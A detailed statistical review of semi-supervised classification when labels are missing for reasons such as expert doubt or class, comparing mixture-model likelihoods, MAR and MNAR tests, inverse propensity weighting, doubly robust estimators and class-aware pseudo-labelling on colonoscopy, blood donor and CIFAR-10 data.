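Ahfock and McLachlan show that the partly labelled sample is more informative about every combination of β₀ and β₁ if, for each one, the pattern of missing labels adds more information than is lost with the labels. The squared version can never meet this condition if ξ₁ has to be estimated. The error rate can still fall, because multiplying all the log-odds by the same number does not move the boundary.

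The entropy version differs slightly because the chance of a missing label levels off among the clearest cases, at a point that depends on the slope. For the expert with α₀ = −3 and α₁ = 6, this gives just about enough information to make up for the missing labels. But it relies on the curve having exactly the assumed shape, and in practice nobody knows the shape that well.

An example by Wang and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. The classes have means of 0.6 and −0.6, half the labels are missing, and α₁ = 3. The distance between the means determines the slope, while the boundary stays at 0 by symmetry. With full labels, the information about this distance is 0.25 per case. Wang and colleagues report that 0.41 would be lost if every label were missing, but this must be an error because it is more than the total, and their formula gives 0.14.

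With the corrected value, losing half the labels at random leaves an information of 0.18. If the expert skips the hard cases instead, and the analyst already knows α₀ and α₁, the full likelihood has an information of 0.28, which is more than with full labels. The analyst would normally have to estimate α₀ and α₁, and the information is then only about 0.20. Nearly all the benefit of the missing-label pattern disappears because a different distance between the means, combined with a different expert, would produce almost the same pattern.

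### If the expert's doubts are not centred on the boundary

Every model so far assumes that experts are most likely to skip a case when both classes are equally probable. But a doctor who considers a missed tumour worse than a false alarm may write "tumour present" at a modest probability, and "no tumour" only when almost certain. The scans left unlabelled are then centred on cases where a tumour is less likely than not.

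Suppose that the expert in the artificial example skips the same kind of range as before, but centred on a posterior probability of 0.38 for class 1 instead of 0.5. The centre of the gaps is then x = −0.25. The labels are still MAR, and the ignoring likelihood still puts the boundary at 0 in a large sample. The full likelihood is based on the incorrect assumption that the gaps are centred on the boundary. About 73% of its information about the boundary comes from the gaps, so to a first approximation it puts the boundary 73% of the way from 0 to their centre, at −0.18.

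The table shows what this does to the expected error rate, again to a first approximation. The best possible rate is 15.87%.

| Method | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All labels present | 16.11% | 15.89% |
| Ignoring likelihood | 16.34% | 15.91% |
| Full likelihood, gaps centred on the boundary | 15.99% | 15.88% |
| Full likelihood, gaps centred on a posterior of 0.38 | 16.4% | 16.3% |

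With 1,000 cases, the full likelihood gains 0.03 percentage points over the ignoring likelihood if its model is right, and loses about 0.4 points if the missing labels are off-centre. The high relative efficiencies are ratios of very small numbers, because a mixture model with the correct form already finds the boundary well. At this sample size, the full likelihood loses its advantage once the missing labels are centred on a posterior of about 0.46. With 100 cases, the potential gain is larger, and the centre can fall to about 0.39 before the full likelihood does worse. The argument for the full likelihood is therefore strongest in small samples, although its model is also hardest to check there.

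The bias grows with the predicted efficiency. In the setting with an efficiency of 40.4, about 99% of the information about the boundary comes from the pattern of missing labels. The estimated boundary would then almost exactly follow the centre of the region where labels tend to be missing, even if the classes meet elsewhere.

Ordinary mistakes by the expert matter less if they are independent. Small errors in both directions blur the edges of the unlabelled region, which makes it less informative but doesn't move its centre. Errors that all go in the same direction shift the centre and bias the classifier.

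An analyst could add a parameter for where the missing labels are centred. With a single feature, the missing labels would then no longer help to estimate the boundary in the squared version, because a shift in their centre could come from either the boundary or the expert's habits. With several features, they could still help to estimate the boundary's direction, but not its position. The improvement in position therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the expert's doubts peak at even odds.

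Comparing the two fits offers some protection. In the example with 1,000 cases, the boundaries from the full and the ignoring likelihood would differ by about three standard errors, which should make an analyst suspicious. With 100 cases, they would differ by only about one standard error, and the difference would probably go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues derive standard errors that remain valid when the model of the classes or of the missing labels is wrong. These measure how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, but they don't correct its bias.

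### Mixed reasons for gaps and other link functions

Another likely error is to assume that all the missing labels have the same cause. Some are missing because the case was hard and others because a form was lost. If a model assumes that missingness depends only on difficulty, an unlabelled clear case is very improbable, so even a few such cases flatten the fitted curve.

McLachlan and Wu allow for both causes. A label goes missing at random with probability ρ, and otherwise the expert skips the case with probability q(x), which gives

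Pr(m = 1 | x) = ρ + (1 − ρ)q(x).

If nobody recorded why each label is missing, the algorithm estimates the chance that a gap is of the random kind, which is ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)q(x)]. With ρ = 0.1 and the expert from the artificial example, the chance is 13% for a gap on the boundary and 63% for one at x = 2.3. Gaps among the clear cases therefore have less influence on the estimate of the expert's rule.

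Knowing why each label was missing made little difference in a simulated sample of 1,000 cases. The true ρ was 0.10, and the estimates were 0.102 with the causes and 0.105 without them. The two fits classified 80.6% and 80.9% of the unlabelled cases correctly. However, the labels in this simulation went missing exactly as the model assumes.

McLachlan and Wu's second test is more demanding. They took records of 748 blood donors and hid 75 labels at random, along with another 91 for donors on whom several classifiers disagreed. The second group is hard to classify, but no entropy formula generated it. They fitted three models of the gaps, each with equal and with unequal covariance matrices for the two classes, and counted how many of the 166 hidden labels each one predicted correctly. The shares they report correspond to these numbers:

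| Model of the gaps | Equal covariances | Unequal covariances |
|---|---|---|
| All gaps random | 97 | 90 |
| All gaps depend on entropy | 94 | 91 |
| Mixed | 99 | 102 |

The model in which all missing labels depend on entropy did no better than the one that treats them as random. With unequal covariances, its estimated coefficient was only 0.04, which made it nearly equivalent to the random model. On the same data, the mixed model gave estimates of 24.8 for the coefficient and 0.109 for ρ, the latter close to the 10% of labels that had been hidden at random.

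The mixed model did best in both columns, but the differences are small for 166 cases and come from a single data set. All the fits are also poor. With equal covariances, the log loss was 0.72 for the entropy model and 0.66 for the mixed one, compared with 0.69 for giving every donor a probability of one half. Modelling the missing labels can hardly improve a classifier whose features contain so little information about the classes.

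The method is easy to try with the R package *SSLfmm* (McLachlan and Wu, 2026), which fits all three models and includes the blood donor data. McLachlan and Wu released version 0.2.2 on 30 September 2026. An earlier R package by Lyu, Ahfock and colleagues covers only missingness that depends on entropy.

Liao and Lyu (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom*, change the formula for the gaps in two ways. They measure difficulty by margin confidence, the difference between the highest and second-highest posterior class probability. For two classes this is |2τ₁(x) − 1|, and the entropy is approximately log 2 minus half its square. The approximation is good for posteriors between 0.2 and 0.8. They also replace the logistic curve with the Aranda–Ordaz function,

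q(x) = 1 − (1 + λe^η)^(−1/λ),

where η is a linear function of the squared margin confidence. Setting λ = 1 gives the logistic curve. Other values let the chance of a gap approach 0 and 1 at different speeds. This makes the curve more flexible, but its peak stays at even odds, so it does not help with an expert whose doubts are off-centre.

In Liao and Lyu's main simulation, 70% of labels were missing. The new curve and the logistic curve had almost identical log losses, 0.675 and 0.673, while a logistic regression that ignores the missingness mechanism had a log loss of 0.97. This comparison shows little about the value of modelling the missingness, because the mixture model also uses the features of the unlabelled cases and the logistic regression does not. Fitting the mixture model with a likelihood that ignores the mechanism would have separated the two effects. The logistic regression's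 result is also surprisingly bad, since logistic regression on MAR labels is consistent when the log-odds are linear, as they are for the normal classes with equal covariances in this simulation.

They also tried the method on 19,020 recordings from a gamma-ray telescope, hiding labels according to a MAR rule. The method ranked the recordings better than logistic regression when 50% to 70% of labels were missing. Its advantage shrank as more labels were hidden, and logistic regression did better when about 90% were missing.

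## How can one tell from real data why labels are missing?

Because the full likelihood can bias a classifier if experts skip cases for reasons other than difficulty, an analyst needs some evidence about the missing-label mechanism before modelling it. Ahfock and McLachlan look for that evidence by checking whether the unlabelled cases are harder to classify than the labelled ones:

1. Fit a mixture model to the data.
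2. Use it to compute the posterior class probabilities of every case, labelled or not, and from these the entropy.
3. Compare the entropies of the two groups, for example with a Mann–Whitney test, which asks whether cases from one group tend to rank above cases from the other.
4. Estimate the chance of a missing label at each level of entropy, by taking the share of unlabelled cases among those with similar entropy.

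The R package by Lyu and colleagues draws both comparisons from a preliminary fit.

### How circular is this?

Labelled cases look easier to classify than they are, because the model used to measure each case's difficulty was fitted partly to their labels. Each labelled case pulls the estimated mean of its class towards itself. For normal classes with a known common covariance matrix, the log-odds of a labelled case favour its own class by p/n more, on average, than those of a new case from that class, where p is the number of features and n is the number of labelled cases in the class. With four features, the excess is a harmless 0.13 when the class has 31 labelled cases, but 1.0 when it has four. Labelled and unlabelled cases would therefore differ somewhat in entropy even if the labels were missing completely at random (MCAR).

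An analyst can measure this artefact by hiding a random fifth of the recorded labels and refitting the model. If the cases whose labels were newly hidden have higher entropy than the cases that kept their labels, overfitting must be the reason, since the hidden labels were chosen at random.

Biased estimates are a second problem. A labelled-only fit to clear cases can make the log-odds too steep, as in the artificial example, and so understate every entropy. This doesn't affect a rank test, because the order of the cases stays the same. It is worse if the boundary shifts into the unlabelled region, as it did when the cases between −2 and 0 lacked labels, because the fit then overstates the difficulty of the cases there. The full likelihood would be the worst choice for step 1, because it moves the boundary towards the unlabelled cases by design.

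### Three data sets

Ahfock and McLachlan applied the procedure to three biomedical data sets. The first contains fluorescence measurements of 11,792 cells from a flow cytometer, an instrument that measures cells one at a time. The second contains fetal heart traces that three obstetricians had judged normal, suspect or pathological. The third is the colonoscopy data with seven doctors.

The table below gives entropy as a percentage of its maximum. The averages are taken on a log-odds scale, which gives more weight to differences among very clear cases. The last column is calculated from the Mann–Whitney statistics.

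| Data | Cases | Unlabelled | Average entropy, labelled | Average entropy, unlabelled | Chance that a random unlabelled case has higher entropy than a random labelled one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 11,792 | 333 | 0.4% | 37% | 94% |
| Fetal heart traces | 669 | 268 | 0.8% | 13% | 78% |
| Colonoscopy | 152 | 24 | 9% | 45% | 67% |

The unlabelled cases had higher entropy than the labelled ones in all three datasets. The p-values were below 10⁻¹⁶ for the cells and the heart traces, and the p-value was 0.004 for the colonoscopy data.

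The p-values make these results look more surprising than they are. Experts label cells by drawing boundaries, called "gates", around groups of cells in a plot of the measurements. Cells outside every gate get no label, and these tend to lie between the groups. In the heart data, the obstetricians classified the 268 unlabelled traces as "suspect", and Ahfock and McLachlan recoded this as a missing label. "Suspect" may describe an intermediate state of health, in which case these traces would lie between the other two groups however confident the obstetricians were. Ahfock and McLachlan also kept only four of the ten types of trace, because most of the suspect traces belonged to these types.

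The 152 colonoscopy records probably come from only 76 lesions, each filmed under two kinds of light. If the second film of a lesion adds no new information, the p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.03, and the p-value for the other reported test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, rises from 0.01 to about 0.10.

### The colonoscopy data again

Wang and colleagues reused these data in 2026, with 76 videos. Like Lyu and colleagues, they gave a lesion a histology label only if all seven endoscopists (four experts and three beginners) agreed on whether it needed resection (surgical removal). Only four of the 35 labelled lesions did not need resection.

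They fitted a normal model with equal covariance matrices to the 35 labelled lesions alone, then used it to compute each lesion's entropy. The unlabelled lesions tended to have higher entropy, and the estimated chance of a missing label generally rose with entropy. But only four lesions determined the mean of the second class, so the overfitting described above could account for part of the difference.

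Next they fitted the full likelihood with three different curves for the probability that a label is missing. To measure the error rate, they trained on a random 90% of the lesions, checked the predictions for the rest against histology, and repeated this 200 times. The average error was 13.25% with the logistic curve, and 13.38% and 14.13% with the other two. A model trained on the true labels of all the training lesions had an error of 17.75%.

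At face value, 35 labels and a model of why the others are missing gave better results than a complete set of labels. An earlier analysis by Lyu and colleagues helps interpret this result. It used the same 35 labels, allowed unequal covariance matrices and left out one lesion at a time.

| Analysis | Full likelihood, 35 labels | Ignoring likelihood, 35 labels | All 76 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 15.8% (12 lesions) | 21.1% (16 lesions) | 17.1% (13 lesions) |
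| Wang and colleagues | 13.25% | not reported | 17.75% |

In the earlier analysis, the full likelihood beat complete labelling by one lesion. In the later one, the difference of 4.5 percentage points is equivalent to three to four lesions out of 76. Each test set held about eight lesions, of which only about two did not need resection. Repeating the split 200 times averages out the variation between splits, but the result still depends on which 76 lesions were in the sample. If the two models disagreed on just four lesions and the full likelihood classified all four correctly, chance alone would produce a result as one-sided as this, in either direction, one time in eight.

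Extra data also complicate the comparison between 35 labels and 76. No endoscopist skipped a lesion; Wang and colleagues constructed the gaps in the labels from the seven opinions. The full likelihood therefore used a summary of seven opinions on every lesion, which the fully labelled model did not use. That is legitimate, but a hospital would have to pay for those opinions.

In 2019 Ahfock and McLachlan used histology labels, including those they then treated as missing, to select four features out of 700. Wang and colleagues also use four features, numbered 294, 441, 472 and 486, but don't explain the choice. If they selected these in a similar way, the test lesions helped to choose the features, and every error rate in the table is too low.

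The effect could be large. If all 700 features were pure noise, the four that best separated 55 lesions from 21 would still appear to put the classes about 1.5 standard deviations apart. A classifier built on those four would have an apparent error rate of roughly 20%, compared with 28% for recommending resection every time. This calculation assumes the features are independent and pure noise, whereas the real ones surely contain some signal. The selection favours all the models, so it doesn't explain why one beats another, but it makes a difference of a few lesions even harder to interpret.

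### Why the observed data cannot settle the question

Higher entropy among the unlabelled cases is evidence against MCAR, but not evidence that the labels are missing at random (MAR). In the earlier example of the doctor who also knew an unrecorded symptom score w, the share of missing labels is 48% at x = 0, 22% at x = 1 and 3% at x = 2. A plot of this share against entropy would look just as the entropy model predicts, even though the labels are missing not at random (MNAR).

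Unlabelled cases can be harder to classify on average even when difficulty has no effect on which labels are missing. Suppose class 1 makes up 10% of cases in the artificial example, and 60% of its labels are missing compared with 20% in class 2, regardless of the features. Members of a rare class are harder to recognise, so the average entropy is 0.23 for the unlabelled cases and 0.17 for the labelled ones.

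A better plot would not help, because no data can contradict the assumption that labels are missing at random (MAR). At any given x, the analyst can observe the shares of cases labelled class 1, cases labelled class 2 and unlabelled cases. These shares add up to 1, so only two of them are independent. Under MAR there are also two unknowns, the posterior probability of class 1 and the chance of a missing label, and they can be chosen to match any observed shares. If the chance of a missing label can differ between the classes, there are three unknowns, and many combinations fit equally well.

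Among the doctor's patients with x = 1, 74% are labelled as class 1, 4% are labelled as the other class, and 22% are unlabelled. Under MAR, 95% of all patients with this x would belong to class 1. The true share is 88%, and the data are consistent with any share from 74% to 96%.

Assumptions about why data are missing are easier to test when several variables have missing values. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) presents Mohan and Pearl's theorem that MAR is testable if and only if at least two variables have missing values. Even then, a test can refute MAR but never verify it. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) considers two yes-or-no variables, where the observable groups supply eight free numbers and the models have seven parameters. That leaves one number for a test, while a single column of missing labels leaves none.

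Tests for a single column exist, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing evidence. Sportisse and colleagues assume that the chance of a label depends only on the class, and use a likelihood ratio test to check whether that chance is the same for every class. They tried the test on 10,015 images of seven skin conditions. When they hid labels at random, the average p-value was 0.68. When they labelled 70 images of each condition, even though most of the images showed ordinary moles, the p-value was below 0.0001 in all ten runs. The test works well if the assumption holds. But in the symmetric artificial example, an expert who skips hard cases skips both classes equally often, so the test would not detect the selection.

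A normal mixture can play the same role. For the doctor's patients, the features alone imply that 88% of those at x = 1 belong to class 1, but 95% of the labelled patients there do. If the classes really are normal, this discrepancy shows that the labels are MNAR, but if they aren't, it could also arise under MAR.

### Labelling a random sample of the unlabelled cases

The original data don't show the class mix among unlabelled cases, and the direct way to learn it is to label some of them. *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (Noonan, Adediran and colleagues, 2022) studies such follow-up samples. Its test fits a logistic regression of the missing-data indicator m on the features and the outcome, using the original data together with the recovered values. Under MAR, the coefficient of the outcome is zero.

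The test still works if only a random fraction c of the missing values is recovered. Partial recovery multiplies the odds of m = 1 by c for every combination of features and outcome, which adds log c to the intercept and does not change the other coefficients.

In one simulation by Noonan and colleagues, about 300 of 1,000 values of a continuous outcome were missing. The odds that a value was missing fell by 26% for each standard deviation by which the outcome exceeded its prediction from the feature. A test using 90 missing values recovered at random detected this dependence in about 45% of repetitions. Choosing the 90 at random within the most informative range of the feature raised the detection rate to 60%. Random selection is important because one version of the test had a false-alarm rate far from the intended 5% when they instead recovered the cases with the highest or lowest feature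 values.

For class labels, a simple version of the test needs only a count. Predict the class of each follow-up case from labelled cases with the same features, and let p₀ be the share of these predictions that should be right under MAR. If the true share is p₁, the number of follow-up labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is about

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

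| True share below the prediction by | Labels needed if p₀ = 80% | Labels needed if p₀ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 528 | 783 |
| 10 points | 137 | 194 |
| 20 points | 36 | 47 |
| 30 points | 17 | 20 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The formula treats p₀ as known, so it applies only when the labelled subset is large. If the labelled comparison group is no bigger than the follow-up sample, both need to be about twice as large.

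In the doctor's example, if labels were MAR, the likelier class given x would be correct for 81% of the unlabelled patients, but it is correct for only 58%. About 28 follow-up labels would be enough to detect this gap. Counting the follow-up patients in class 1 would not detect it, because the errors on the two sides of the boundary cancel out and class 1 makes up 50% of the patients whether or not labels are MAR.

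The missing labels in the colonoscopy data can be followed up without new labelling, because histology supplies all 41 of them. Labels are missing for 17 of the 21 lesions that did not need resection (81%) and for 24 of the 55 that did (44%). The labels could still be MAR if the four features account for this difference. A regression of m on the features and the true class would test that, though with 41 recovered labels it could detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Wang and colleagues assume MAR in all their models.

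Follow-up labels must also come from a better source than the original ones. Asking the same doctor to look again at a scan marked "unknown" may produce only a guess, and a more reliable but invasive test may be unethical. If some of the chosen cases remain unlabelled, the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

### Recorded reasons and sensitivity analysis

Asking the expert to note why a case has no label takes much less work. "Ran out of time" suggests MCAR if the cases came in random order. "Poor image" suggests MAR if the data set records image quality. "Too hard" is ambiguous, and it helps to know what else the expert had seen. McLachlan and Wu warn that without recorded reasons, the likelihood of their mixed model can be almost flat, so quite different mixtures of random and difficulty-related missing labels fit about equally well.

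If follow-up is impossible, the analyst can at least find out how much the conclusions depend on MAR. Bayes' rule gives a convenient scale for this. At any x,

(odds of class 1 among unlabelled cases) / (odds of class 1 among labelled cases) = R,

where R is the odds of a missing label in class 1 divided by the odds of a missing label in class 2. MAR means R = 1, and a sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation for other values.

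Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients have labels and that 60 of these are ill. Among labelled patients with the same features as the other 400, 20% are ill. If illness doesn't change the odds of a missing label for patients with the same features (R = 1), the estimated total number of ill patients is 60 + 80 = 140. If illness triples those odds, the estimate rises to 231, and if illness divides them by three, the estimate falls to 91. A hospital that would act the same way whether 9% or 23% of these patients were ill doesn't need to know why the labels are missing.

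The data cannot show which values of R are plausible, but similar data sets with known labels can give some idea. In the colonoscopy data, the odds of a missing label were 5.5 times as high for lesions that did not need resection, before allowing for the features. R may also vary with x. For the doctor who knew w, it is about 1/11.5 at x = 1 and 11.5 at x = −1, so an analysis that used the same R for every patient would not detect the problem.

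## What if the chance of a label depends on the hidden class?

If doctors are more likely to label sick patients than healthy ones, the labels are missing not at random (MNAR), and the error can be large. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a bright or a dark scan, and doctors label 60% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones, whatever the scan looks like.

| Scan | Sick | Healthy | Sick and labelled | Healthy and labelled | Unlabelled |
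|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 400 | 100 | 240 | 20 | 240 |
| Dark | 100 | 400 | 60 | 80 | 360 |

Of all patients with a bright scan, 80% are sick, but the share is 92% among the labelled and 67% among the unlabelled. For dark scans, the share is 20% overall, 43% among the labelled and 11% among the unlabelled.

Let c_z = Pr(m = 0 | z) be the propensity of class z, with sick patients as class 1, so that c₁ = 0.6 and c₂ = 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class 1 in the labelled subset are the true odds multiplied by c₁/c₂ = 3. For bright scans, this turns true odds of 4 to 1 into 12 to 1, and collecting more labels in the same way would not correct the error.

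Logistic regression on such labels estimates the slope correctly but adds log 3 ≈ 1.10 to the log-odds of every case. In the artificial example with class means of +1 and −1, the same propensities move the boundary from 0 to −0.55 and raise the error rate from 15.9% to 19.3%.

### Weighting, imputing and combining

Inverse propensity weighting counts each labelled case 1/c_z times. If ℓ(x, z) is the loss of a classifier on a case, the weighted average loss is

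(1/n) Σ (1 − m) ℓ(x, z) / c_z.

The 240 sick patients with labelled bright scans then count as 240/0.6 = 400, and the 20 healthy ones as 20/0.2 = 100, which are the true numbers. Sportisse and colleagues prove that this average is unbiased if the chance of a label depends only on the class and the propensities are correct. Unlabelled cases have zero weight, so their unknown classes don't affect the average.

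Weighting uses the unlabelled cases at most to estimate the propensities, and it gives very large weights to a class with few labels. Imputation fills in the missing labels with predicted class probabilities. For example, one can estimate the share of class 1 by averaging p̂₁(x), the predicted probability of class 1, over all cases. This gives 50% with the correct probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but 68% with the shares from the labelled subset.

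An unlabelled case needs a different probability again, because its lack of a label is evidence about its class. Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025), in *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation*, compute it in the E-step of an EM algorithm as

τ_z(x)(1 − c_z) / [τ₁(x)(1 − c₁) + τ₂(x)(1 − c₂)].

For a bright scan, this gives a class 1 probability of 0.32/0.48, or 67%. The M-step refits the classifier to these fractional labels and re-estimates the propensities from the fractional class counts.

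A doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weighted labelled cases to correct them. For the share of class 1 it is

(1/n) Σ { p̂₁(x) + [(1 − m)/ĉ_z] × [1(z = 1) − p̂₁(x)] },

where 1(z = 1) equals 1 for a case in class 1 and 0 otherwise, and ĉ_z is the estimated propensity. If the propensities are right, the correction removes any error in the predictions on average. Starting from the biased figure of 68%, it subtracts 18 points and arrives at 50%.

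The same idea works for training a classifier. Sportisse and colleagues add to the weighted loss

(λ/n) Σ [1 − (1 − m)/c_z] ℓ_u(x),

where ℓ_u is the loss that a semi-supervised method applies to unlabelled cases and λ sets its influence. With the right propensities, the factor in brackets averages zero within each class, so the added term does not bias the loss.

### Is the combination right if either part is right?

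When labels are missing at random (MAR), either correct propensities or correct predictions are enough. Pham and colleagues say the same holds when the propensities depend on the class, but in that case only correct propensities are enough.

Suppose the analyst has the correct probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, but wrongly believes that every patient had a 40% chance of a label. Averaging the predictions alone would give the right answer, 50%. The doubly robust formula gives 66%, because the labelled subset contains too many sick patients at each kind of scan and the formula treats this as an error in the predictions. In general, with two classes and correct predictions, the bias is

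(c₁/ĉ₁ − c₂/ĉ₂) × E[τ₁(x)τ₂(x)].

The product τ₁τ₂ is largest where the classes overlap, so the correction causes the most bias there. Under MAR, the ratio of true to estimated propensity depends only on x, so it is the same for both classes and the bias disappears.

Hu and colleagues also claim that their method is doubly robust. Sportisse and colleagues point out that the proof assumes perfect imputation, meaning that the model always predicts the right class. In that case τ₁τ₂ is zero everywhere and no correction is needed.

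Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015) had already given a version that works in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*. They impute the class mix among the unlabelled cases, not among all cases. Their estimator requires the correct odds ratio R, which is the odds of a missing label in class 1 divided by the odds in class 2. With the correct R, the estimator is consistent if either the rest of the model for missing labels or the model of the labelled cases is correct.

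In the scan example, the odds of a missing label are 2/3 for sick patients and 4 for healthy ones, so R is 1/6. If an analyst mistakenly doubles both odds, R stays the same but the weights become 2.33 and 9 instead of 1.67 and 5. Weighting alone would then count 700 sick and 900 healthy patients. Miao and colleagues' formula with the correct imputations of 67% and 11% still gives 50%.

They tested the method on a continuous outcome with 40% to 45% of values missing and 1,500 cases per sample. The form of the odds ratio was correct in every test. When only the mechanism model was wrong, the 95% confidence intervals of the doubly robust estimator contained the true mean 95% of the time, compared with 36% for weighting. When only the outcome model was wrong, the doubly robust intervals contained it 96% of the time, compared with 1% for imputation. When both models were wrong, the doubly robust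 intervals contained it 44% of the time.

### Class-aware pseudo-labels

Hu and colleagues applied these ideas to image classification in 2022. They worked with FixMatch, a widely used method that Sohn and colleagues published in 2020. In FixMatch, the network predicts the class of a slightly altered copy of each unlabelled image. If the predicted class has a probability above 0.95, FixMatch trains the network to predict the same class for a strongly altered copy.

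CIFAR-10, one of their data sets, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They kept 50 labels in the most popular class and steadily fewer in the others, down to a single label, about 140 in total. FixMatch rarely made confident predictions for the classes with few labels, so most of its pseudo-labels went to the popular ones. Training on these made the network predict the popular classes even more often.

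Their remedy has two parts. The first, "class-aware propensity", changes the training objective for labelled cases from log p(z | x) to

log [p(z | x) / p(z)],

where p(z) is the network's average predicted probability of class z. If only the class affects labelling, the images of a class look the same with and without labels, so a model of x given z is unbiased. In practice, the extra term pushes down the average prediction for classes with many labels.

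The second part replaces the fixed threshold of 0.95 with

0.95 × [p(z) / largest p(z)]^β,

which is lower for classes that the network predicts less often. With β = 0.5, for instance, a class predicted a tenth as often as the most frequent one would need a probability of only 0.30. The doubly robust version combines both parts with an additional correction.

| Data set | Labels in largest and smallest class | FixMatch | With propensity | With thresholds | Doubly robust |
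|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 and 1 | 56.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 and 1 | 65.6% | 89.5% | 88.2% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 and 1 | 72.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| mini-ImageNet, 100 classes | 50 and 1 | 23.6% | 28.5% | 27.2% | 29.1% |

The gains over FixMatch are large, but either part alone achieves most of them. The doubly robust combination beat the best alternative by over four points in the second row, but by about one point at most in the other settings, and it did slightly worse in three of the ten. With 250 evenly spread labels on CIFAR-10, the method made little difference (94.4% against 94.9% for FixMatch).

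Hu and colleagues also weighted each labelled image by the inverse of the number of labels in its class. This is ordinary inverse propensity weighting, because the full data set has the same number of images in every class. It raised accuracy only from 65.6% to 66.0%. A large network can probably fit 140 labels perfectly whatever their weights, so weighting the labels does little to correct bad pseudo-labels.

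The word "propensity" is also misleading here. Hu and colleagues rewrite their objective as a weighted one, with the propensity

s = log p(z | x) / [log p(z | x) − log p(z)].

If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the class has a share of 0.1, s is −0.05, which cannot be a probability. Sportisse and colleagues make the related objection that the formula includes each class's share but not how often the class is labelled. It therefore favours rare classes, even when a common class has the fewest labels relative to its size.

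### Estimating how often each class is labelled

Sportisse and colleagues estimate the propensities directly, in two ways. One is a moment estimator, which divides the number of labelled cases in a class by n times the estimated share of that class. They estimate the share by averaging the predictions for the class over all cases.

This procedure can reduce the bias even though it starts from biased predictions. In the artificial example with propensities of 0.6 and 0.2, the labelled-only logistic regression estimates the share of class 1 at 62%, when it is actually 50%. The estimated propensities are then 0.48 and 0.26, which corrects part of the bias. Refitting with weights based on these propensities and repeating the process reduces the error in the log-odds from 1.10 to 0.49, then 0.22, then 0.10, so the procedure converges quickly.

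Their other estimator maximises the likelihood, in which a labelled case contributes log[c_z p(z | x)] and an unlabelled one

log[(1 − c₁)p(1 | x) + (1 − c₂)p(2 | x)].

If both classes are equally likely to be labelled, an unlabelled case again has no influence on the classifier. If they are not, a case is more likely to be unlabelled where the class that is labelled less often is more probable. A discriminative model can therefore learn from unlabelled cases without a cluster assumption, but only by relying on the assumption about labelling.

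On the images of skin conditions, with 70 labels for each of seven conditions, Sportisse and colleagues' methods reached an accuracy of about 66%, compared with 58% for ordinary pseudo-labelling and 49% for Hu and colleagues' method. Hu and colleagues' method implied that the same share of each condition had been labelled, although doctors would have labelled only a tiny share of the moles. Moles make up 71% of the images, so if the test images have the same mix, calling every image a mole would be more accurate than any of these methods. On CIFAR-10, where the classes that were common among the labelled images were rare among the unlabelled ones, the differences were much smaller, with 90.9% for FixMatch, 91.1% for Hu and colleagues' method and 91.9% for Sportisse and colleagues'.

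### Methods since 2023

Most later work focuses on the pseudo-labels. *Towards Semi-supervised Learning with Non-random Missing Labels* (2023) records how often pseudo-labels switch from one class to another during training. It models these switches as a random walk between classes and uses the resulting probabilities to adjust new pseudo-labels.

Pham and colleagues use the doubly robust formula only to estimate the class shares, then hold those shares fixed while they train the final classifier. They start from SimPro, a 2024 method that estimates the shares from its own predictions. The doubly robust step made the estimated shares more accurate in nine of ten settings on CIFAR-10, but less accurate in nine of ten on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and at most 50 labels in each.

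Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose in nine of ten settings. The largest gain was from 74.4% to 77.8%, and the other gains were 1.5 points or less. The flaw in the double robustness argument probably matters little here, because the classes barely overlap and τ₁τ₂ is close to zero for most images. It could matter more for medical data with many borderline cases.

When the classes with the fewest labels were the most common among the unlabelled images, training directly on a doubly robust loss gave 67.1% accuracy, against 83.3% for the two-stage method. The rarest labelled class in that setting had about three labels for 4,000 unlabelled images, so each of its labels had a weight of more than 1,000. The loss can also produce impossible targets. With a propensity of 0.1 and a predicted probability of 0.8 for the true class, the target probability is 0.8 + 0.2/0.1 = 2.8.

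The estimated class shares can be unreliable. *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) reports that SimPro's estimates get worse when the class shares in the unlabelled data follow no standard pattern, because even confident pseudo-labels can contain many errors. *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (Hou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) finds that such estimates fail when labels are extremely scarce, such as four per class.

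Hou and colleagues therefore use a method, SAGE, that does not estimate the shares. It relies mainly on which unlabelled images resemble each other, directly or through a chain of similar images, and gives uncertain pseudo-labels less weight. This avoids one source of error, but it also provides no estimate of the missing-label mechanism. They report an average gain in accuracy of 8.52% on five benchmarks.

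### When ambiguity causes the gaps

All the methods that estimate propensities assume that the features do not affect labelling once the class is known. An expert who skips ambiguous cases violates this assumption, and the correction can then make a correct answer wrong.

In the earlier example, class 1 makes up 10% of cases, and the expert skips every case whose more likely class has a posterior probability below 0.88. The expert therefore labels only 32% of class 1 but 86.5% of class 2. If the labels give the true class, ordinary logistic regression still finds the right boundary at x = 1.10.

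A class-aware method attributes the difference in labelling rates to the class. Even if the rates are exactly right, weighting by their inverses adds log(0.865/0.32) ≈ 1.0 to the log-odds of class 1. The boundary moves to 0.60, and a case at the true boundary gets a class 1 probability of 0.73 instead of 0.50. The error rate rises from 7.0% to 8.4%, although the weighted labels match the overall share of class 1. Class-dependent thresholds could make this worse, because they accept less certain pseudo-labels for the rare class, whose unlabelled members are mostly borderline cases.

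An analyst can look for this problem by comparing the features of the weighted labelled cases with those of all cases. If the class alone determines the chance of a label, the two distributions should be the same. Here they differ, because no labelled case lies between x = 0.10 and x = 2.10, but 19% of all cases do.

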